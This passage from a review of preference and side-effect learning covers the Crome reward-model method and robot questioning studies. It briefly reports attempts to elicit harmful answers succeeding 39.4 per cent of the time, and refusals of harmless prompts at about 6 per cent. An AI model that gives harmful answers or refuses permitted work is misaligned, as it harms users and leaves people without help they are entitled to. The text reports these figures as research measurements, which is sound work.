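The number of irrelevant attributes appears only inside a logarithm. With five relevant attributes, going from 100 irrelevant ones to 10,000 roughly doubles the number of pairs needed to keep the second term the same. But the first term doesn't shrink with more data, and the proof guarantees exact weights only if there are more than 80 relevant attributes for every nonzero weight. The experiments used five attributes, too few for that guarantee to apply. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that real edits change irrelevant features too, as when a clearer answer becomes longer, which is one reason they add ties.

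The benchmark results are better evidence. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of three reward models built on Gemma-2-9B ranked correctly. The middle one uses RRM, an earlier method that adds answers from other questions. reWordBench alters the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test, with changes such as paraphrases and typos that should mostly preserve their meaning.

| Test | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
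|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs like the training data | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety questions only | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome's advantage appears only on data unlike the training set, as one would expect if it reduces reliance on spurious correlates that still help prediction on familiar data. But in a second type of reward model, which scores each answer separately, Crome scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions (66 per cent against 69).

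Some of the improvement probably comes from information about good answers contained in the contrasts Gemini wrote. When a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, wrote the contrasts, the lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself helps, but about half of the advantage depended on which model wrote the contrasts.

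A language model chose the attributes and wrote the contrasts for Crome's training, and no person objected to anything. The original preferences come from a dataset whose answers GPT-4 scored, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), although Srivastava and colleagues call them human. The dataset's own paper, *UltraFeedback* (2023), also describes the scores as AI feedback. The results show that contrasts and ties can make a reward model less dependent on superficial features, but not that a person who disliked an answer disliked it for one of the five listed attributes, or that she would call Crome's ties equal. For example, Gemini listed conciseness as relevant to the global warming question, but a reader who wanted a thorough explanation might not care about it. Yang and colleagues separate the irrelevant attributes inside the reward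 model, which leaves no contrast pairs for a person to check.

### When "it doesn't matter" is wrong

Setting a feature's weight to zero has a much broader effect than granting a permission. If the owner lets Zhang and colleagues' agent dirty a carpet, the permission applies only to that carpet. But if she says that a broken vase is as good as an intact one, and the robot sets the weight on breakage to zero, it will ignore breakage everywhere.

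A truthful answer can still lead to the wrong penalty. Suppose an owner minds breakage only when the object is hers. She will say she doesn't mind whether a neighbour's discarded vase is broken. If she later objects to her own vase being broken, no single weight on breakage fits both answers. A robot that averages them will be too careless with her vases and too careful with discarded ones. It should instead add a term that combines breakage and ownership.

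A tie can also mislead the robot if the owner minds both breakage and noise, because a broken vase can hide her objection to the noise. The robot should therefore build its ties mainly from scenes she accepts, and repeat the important ties in different settings.

Needless caution has a cost too, and the robot can compare the two. Let p be the probability that a feature matters after the owner has said it doesn't, H the cost of the harm if it does, and R the cost of avoiding it. Avoiding it is worthwhile as long as

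$$pH > R.$$

Suppose a broken vase is as bad for her as a 50-minute delay, and a route that avoids any risk to the vase takes one minute longer than one that would certainly break it. The detour is worth taking unless p is below 2 per cent. If the robot starts with p at 50 per cent and her answers are right 90 per cent of the time, one answer of "it doesn't matter" lowers p to 10 per cent. The expected harm from the shorter route is then equivalent to a 5-minute delay, so the robot should still take the detour. A second, independent answer of "it doesn't matter" lowers p to 1.2 per cent, which justifies the shorter route. If the shorter route would only bleach the vase, and that is as bad as a 2-minute delay, one such answer is enough to justify taking it.

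Over many trips, the detours can outweigh the risk to the vase. One detour a day adds up to about six hours in a year, while the vase can break only once, and the owner's objection would then correct the penalty. If p is 10 per cent, the total burden of the detours exceeds the expected harm after five days. A robot could reasonably take that risk with a cheap vase, but not with an heirloom or a person's safety. The robot must also be able to learn from the objection. If it has fixed the weight at exactly zero, or trained on hundreds of copies of the mistaken tie, one new complaint will hardly change its behaviour.

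Srivastava and colleagues measured both kinds of error for language models. They had a model write 32 answers to each prompt and used a reward model to select one. Attempts to obtain a harmful answer succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time when the reward model was trained with Crome, compared with 42.1 per cent with ordinary training. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 5.8 to 6.0 per cent, a difference that could be chance. If the increase is real, and one prompt in 100 is harmful, Crome is better overall only if a harmful answer is at least eight times as bad as a needless refusal.

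## How many questions people answer, and how well

A language model can write thousands of contrasts for a reward model without anyone having to judge them. But a robot learning what its owner objects to depends on the owner's patience, so its designer needs to know how many questions the owner will answer and how often the answers will be good.

### What people ask when they are learning

Cakmak and Thomaz, who sorted a robot's questions into label, feature and demonstration queries, first studied which kinds people ask when they are learning a task. Twelve people each learned four tasks from pairs of short videos. The tasks were abstract versions of household chores, such as stacking coloured circles in place of making a sandwich, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. They had to ask at least three questions about each task, with no upper limit, and then performed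 it in two new arrangements.

Each person asked an average of 41 questions in about 25 minutes. Feature queries made up 82 per cent of them, label queries 14 per cent and demonstration queries 4 per cent. The feature queries came in four forms, shown here with examples about a vase.

| Form | Share of feature queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Must the feature have this value? (invariance) | 35% | Does the vase have to stay on this shelf? |
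| Does the feature matter? (relevance) | 28% | Does it matter where the vase stands? |
| May the feature have this value? (value test) | 27% | Can the vase stand on the windowsill? |
| Which values may it have? (value request) | 10% | Where can the vase stand? |

Participants acted out or pointed to what they meant in 59 per cent of their feature queries. One person demonstrated several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. A robot can also demonstrate a feature that has no everyday name. Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, suggest that it ask the feature query with a one-feature contrast, moving back and forth between two values of the feature while holding everything else constant.

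The figure of 41 doesn't show how many questions people would answer, because the experimenter answered them. It also reflects how unfamiliar the tasks were, since people have less to ask about a task they already know, such as making a sandwich.

### Three kinds of question from a robot

In their second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Each person demonstrated a skill twice by moving Simon's arm, then invited questions. Simon asked two scripted questions per skill. For the cereal, it performed a pouring motion and asked whether it could pour like that. For the salt, it moved its arm to a new starting position and asked for a demonstration from there. For the drink, it asked whether it should keep the bottle's orientation at the start and whether it could pour from different heights.

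| Query | Simon's time to ask (seconds) | Person's time to answer (seconds) | Total (seconds) | People who found it smartest | People who found it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 | 3.3 | 17.4 | 3 | 10 |
| Feature | 9.6 | 7.2 | 16.7 | 13 | 5 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 | 24.1 | 31.4 | 2 | 3 |

The preference for feature queries as the smartest was significant (p = 0.001), but the differences in ease were not. People also disagreed about which questions gave the robot the most information. Label queries got the quickest answers, but Simon had to perform a whole motion before asking one, so the whole exchange took slightly longer than one with a feature query. A robot that showed a photograph instead of performing a motion could ask label queries faster.

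A few very slow replies raised the average answer time for feature queries. Some participants, none of them native English speakers, didn't understand the question, and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without these cases, the average falls from 7.2 to 4.1 seconds, close to that for label queries. Cakmak and Thomaz still count the repetitions as a drawback of feature queries, because the need to repeat a question suggests that it is harder to interpret. Every feature query was about the soft drink and every label query was about the cereal, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the question's type from that of its subject.

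17 of 18 people answered label queries with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for feature queries. Some of these answers left out a condition. One participant approved a pouring motion but wrote in the questionnaire that it "would only work for a full box of cereal". Another couldn't say yes or no to pouring from different heights because "it depended". Several people explained their answers only in the questionnaire because they doubted that Simon would understand.

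If an owner minds breakage only when the things are hers, a plain "yes" would also leave out that condition. Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots learn to handle answers like "sometimes". The robot could then ask what the answer depends on and test that condition with a contrastive query.

### A robot that never stops asking

People are unlikely to tire of six questions. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) tested a robot that asked more. In the study, 24 people taught the robot, Simon, to recognise simple figures, each made of two paper shapes. A house, for example, was a pink triangle of any size above a square of any size or colour. The teacher laid out two pieces and told Simon whether they made a house. Simon could then ask for a change, such as replacing the bottom piece with a large pink circle.

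Each person first taught Simon one figure while it asked no questions. In three later sessions, Simon asked a question after every example, only when examples had stopped being useful, or only when the teacher invited one. Participants decided when to end each session, and the researchers told them they could ignore Simon's requests.

When the robot Simon asked no questions, only 6 of the 24 people taught it the figure exactly. Simon learned significantly more accurately when it asked questions, with no significant difference between the three ways of timing them. People also found the robot more intelligent and generally more enjoyable to teach when it asked questions. But the session without questions always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Each way of timing the questions was also paired with a different figure.

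When Simon asked questions constantly, some participants liked not having to think about what to show next, while others felt bombarded or felt that they had only a minor role in the teaching. On a scale from 1 (the teacher had complete control) to 7 (Simon did), participants rated these sessions 4.46 on average, significantly higher than the other sessions. When they chose between the two robots that asked less often, two thirds preferred the one that waited for an invitation. The other third liked having Simon decide when to ask, partly because it took less effort.

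People answered a larger share of Simon's questions when it asked constantly than when it asked less often, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues expected. One likely reason is that many of the questions Simon asked when it asked less often were useless. Simon could ask the teacher to replace only one piece at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to reach an informative arrangement and learned nothing from the first. Some participants noticed this, tested Simon on the intermediate arrangement and found that it already knew the answer. Cakmak and colleagues also suspect that teachers who had led from the start were reluctant to hand over control later.

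*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes an earlier pilot with nine people in which the robot Simon couldn't speak. It asked for a new piece by pointing, looking at a group of shapes and lighting its ears in the colour it wanted. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures misread them, sometimes taking red ears for anger. One of the two who understood Simon thought it inefficient to change a single piece at a time. He said he sometimes wanted to "disobey" it and sometimes gave in out of "pity".

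His complaint applies to a robot that works through one-feature contrasts. The small steps make each answer easy to interpret, but the owner may think the robot is wasting her time, especially if she can see where the questions are heading. The robot could help by explaining why it is asking, or by letting her skip ahead and name the feature. Answers given out of pity are also a concern, because she may not look closely at the scenes.

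### Near-identical options

A one-feature contrast shows two scenes that are almost the same, and researchers who train robots on comparisons often try to avoid such pairs. In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between clips of simulated robots and let them skip pairs they couldn't judge. A known reward gave each clip a score. When two clips had closer scores, people skipped the pair more often, and their choices agreed with the scores less often.

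CLARIFY uses the skipped pairs to choose better questions. A network represents each clip as a point in an abstract space. Training moves two points apart if a person could choose between the clips, and together if the person skipped the pair. It also groups preferred clips together and rejected clips together. The program then favours new pairs whose points are separated by distances at which people have usually managed to choose.

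On a simulated walking task with 100 questions per run, people gave a preference for 63 per cent of the pairs that CLARIFY selected, and 87 per cent of those preferences agreed with the scores. When an earlier method selected pairs by looking for disagreement among several reward models, people gave a preference for 53 per cent, and 67 per cent of those agreed. People therefore gave about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones per 100 questions with CLARIFY, compared with 36 and 18 with the earlier method. But choosing only the pairs that should be easiest to judge made learning worse in tests with a simulated teacher, probably because the questions became too similar.

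These results need not conflict with the pilot by Basu and colleagues, in which consistency rose as the program chose pairs that differed in fewer features. Mu and colleagues varied how far apart the clips were in value, and two scenes can differ in only one feature and still be far apart in value. Suppose the owner's weights are −4 for a broken vase, −3.5 for a soaked carpet and −0.5 for a scratch, and she doesn't care about colour. With β = 1, the noisily rational choice model predicts the following.

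| Choice | Features that differ | Difference in value | Chance of picking the better scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact or broken vase | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Intact or scratched vase | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Broken vase on a dry carpet, or intact vase on a soaked one | 2 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Red or blue vase | 1 | 0 | Neither is better |

In the model, the scratch and the soaked carpet are equally difficult because difficulty depends only on the difference in value. People probably find the scratch easier because they don't have to weigh one harm against another. Participants in the kidney study did have to weigh harms in the choices that were less stable. The higher β that Basu and colleagues estimated would fit this explanation, but their participants also named a feature with each choice, which may have made them think harder.

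A one-feature contrast therefore spares people from weighing one harm against another, though a small harm can still be hard to judge. If the feature doesn't matter at all, the choice is hard only because people have to pick a winner. Mu and colleagues leave skipped pairs out of the data that trains the reward. But some of those pairs are ties, which would be the most useful answers for ruling out redness as the feature a person objects to.

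A skipped pair is still ambiguous, because the owner may value both scenes equally or may have missed a hairline crack. The robot should offer "equally good" and "I can't tell" as separate answers. It could also point out what it changed, although this may lead her to object to something she would never have noticed at home.

### Long series of questions

Survey researchers have tested whether people answer less carefully during a long series of choices. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Analysis* (2018), Bansak and colleagues asked online respondents to make up to 30 choices between options described by several attributes. Satisficing, which means giving an answer that is good enough to move on without considering the question carefully, increased only slightly with the number of choices. The team concluded that similar surveys can include dozens of choices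 without a substantial loss of quality. Their 2021 follow-up, *Beyond the Breaking Point?*, found that longer lists of attributes also did fairly little harm to the quality of answers.

Most of the searches described earlier would fit within 30 questions, but learning every pairwise interaction among ten features would take 56 scenes.

But survey respondents have set time aside and usually get paid, while a robot may interrupt its owner as she cooks. *To Ask or Not To Ask* (2024) addresses this problem for robots that help people eat. In an online study, participants worked on a distracting task while a simulated robot asked for help every one or two minutes. The questions called for different kinds of answer, since choosing a label may take less effort than an open-ended reply. The researchers used the results to build a model that predicts a person's workload, and the feeding robot uses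 this prediction to help decide whether to ask.

The robot can also ask for one long answer instead of many short ones. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) compares several ways for people with paralysis to tell an assistive robot what they prefer. Comparing every pair of robot settings takes 153 questions for a single context. Alternatively, people can watch the whole task in phases and comment in their own words. Their comments ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73. The robot would still need a few contrasts to check these comments, as it would for any stated reason.

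### Willingness to help with side effects

People say they are willing to help a robot avoid side effects. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) reports an online survey with 180 valid responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car. The household robot sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. About 77 per cent of respondents said they would tolerate this, and 74 per cent said they would put up a protective sheet. For the car, 88 per cent would tolerate a bumpy ride over potholes, but 57 per cent would tolerate hard braking at stop signs.

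Saisubramanian (2021), in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, adds that respondents were willing to give the system feedback, which she describes as the simplest way to interact with it. They were also generally willing to let it take a longer route. However, the respondents were imagining these situations, so their answers don't show whether they would keep responding to repeated questions about the same object.

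People's tolerance for side effects also affects which questions are worth asking. Some people who would put up with a wet wall may not want to discuss it. About a third of the respondents said their trust in the household robot might suffer if the side effects continued. So a robot could reasonably let a minor problem pass once and ask about it if it recurs.

Methods for learning side-effect penalties have often assumed that people will answer many more questions. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) gave their simulated agents up to 7,000 answers. In one task, a car had to avoid splashing water on pedestrians. When the agents asked about randomly chosen actions, about 500 answers were enough to reduce side effects considerably.

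If a person took as long over each question as Simon's teachers did over a label query, 500 questions would take 2.4 hours and 7,000 would take 34 hours. Even counting only the time spent answering, 7,000 would take more than six hours.

The car's penalty model used only three features: whether the car was going fast, whether there was a puddle and whether a pedestrian was nearby. These have eight combinations, so if nothing else affects the penalty and the answers are correct, eight well-chosen questions could replace the 500. The random questions repeated the same few combinations in different places on the map. The waste is even clearer in the environment-shaping paper, where an agent with a budget of 500 answers that didn't generalise from them did about as badly as one that learned nothing. When a person disapproved an action, the agent could choose another that was just as harmful.

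Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that real people would find it hard to put an exact number on the harm from an action, or to approve an action without seeing what the robot does next. Correcting the robot as it works teaches it more per answer, but someone has to watch it constantly. Demonstrations don't require that supervision, but they give the robot no information about situations the person never enters.

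Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose among such formats. The robot first identifies the situations where feedback would be most useful, then picks a format based on how much it can expect to learn, how much effort the format takes and how likely the person is to respond. They evaluated the method in simulation, so effort and response rates still have to be measured in studies of real people.

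### Numbers set by researchers

In most of the user studies, the researchers fixed the number of questions. The table includes demonstrations where a study asked for those instead.

| Study | People | Requests per person | Who set the number | Burden or quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Thomaz, questions from Simon | 18 | 6 questions | Researchers | 10 people found label queries easiest |
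| Cakmak and colleagues, constant questioning | 24 | A question after each labelled example | Participants, by ending the session | Some found it easy, others felt bombarded |
| Basu and colleagues | 10 | 40 comparisons, 20 of them with a feature query | Researchers | Naming a feature made comparing feel easier |
| Peng and colleagues, counterfactual demonstrations | 20 | 12 tasks | Researchers | 79% correct when the edit broke the stated goal |
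| Forsey-Smerek and colleagues | 12 | 200 questions | Researchers | Little gain in satisfaction after 50 answers per preference |
| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | 12 | 18 demonstrations | Researchers | Generally low workload, without time pressure |

Participants in the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues answered 200 questions, which shows that people can get through a long list when they have agreed to do so. People may not choose to answer that many at home, and 200 may not be the most they would answer.

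The sessions in which the robot Simon asked questions constantly come closest to testing how much questioning people will tolerate, because participants could ignore a question or end the session. They tended to keep teaching after Simon had learned the figure, because they underestimated how much it knew. This suggests that people will answer more questions than necessary if they think the robot still needs help. But the participants were volunteers teaching a new robot for an afternoon at most, and the novelty may have kept them interested.

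No study appears to have measured how many one-feature contrasts about side effects people will answer before they stop or become careless. To find out, researchers would have to let people quit whenever they liked and repeat some contrasts to check for consistency. The study would also have to run for weeks in people's homes, since an owner who answers five questions the first time the robot breaks something may ignore its questions after the fourth time.

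For now, a designer has to guess. A good time to ask is right after the owner complains, because she has just shown she cares about the outcome. The robot could ask which feature bothered her and check her answer with one or two contrasts. It could save less urgent questions until she invites them, as most of Simon's teachers preferred. It could also leave alone anything it doesn't yet have permission to change.
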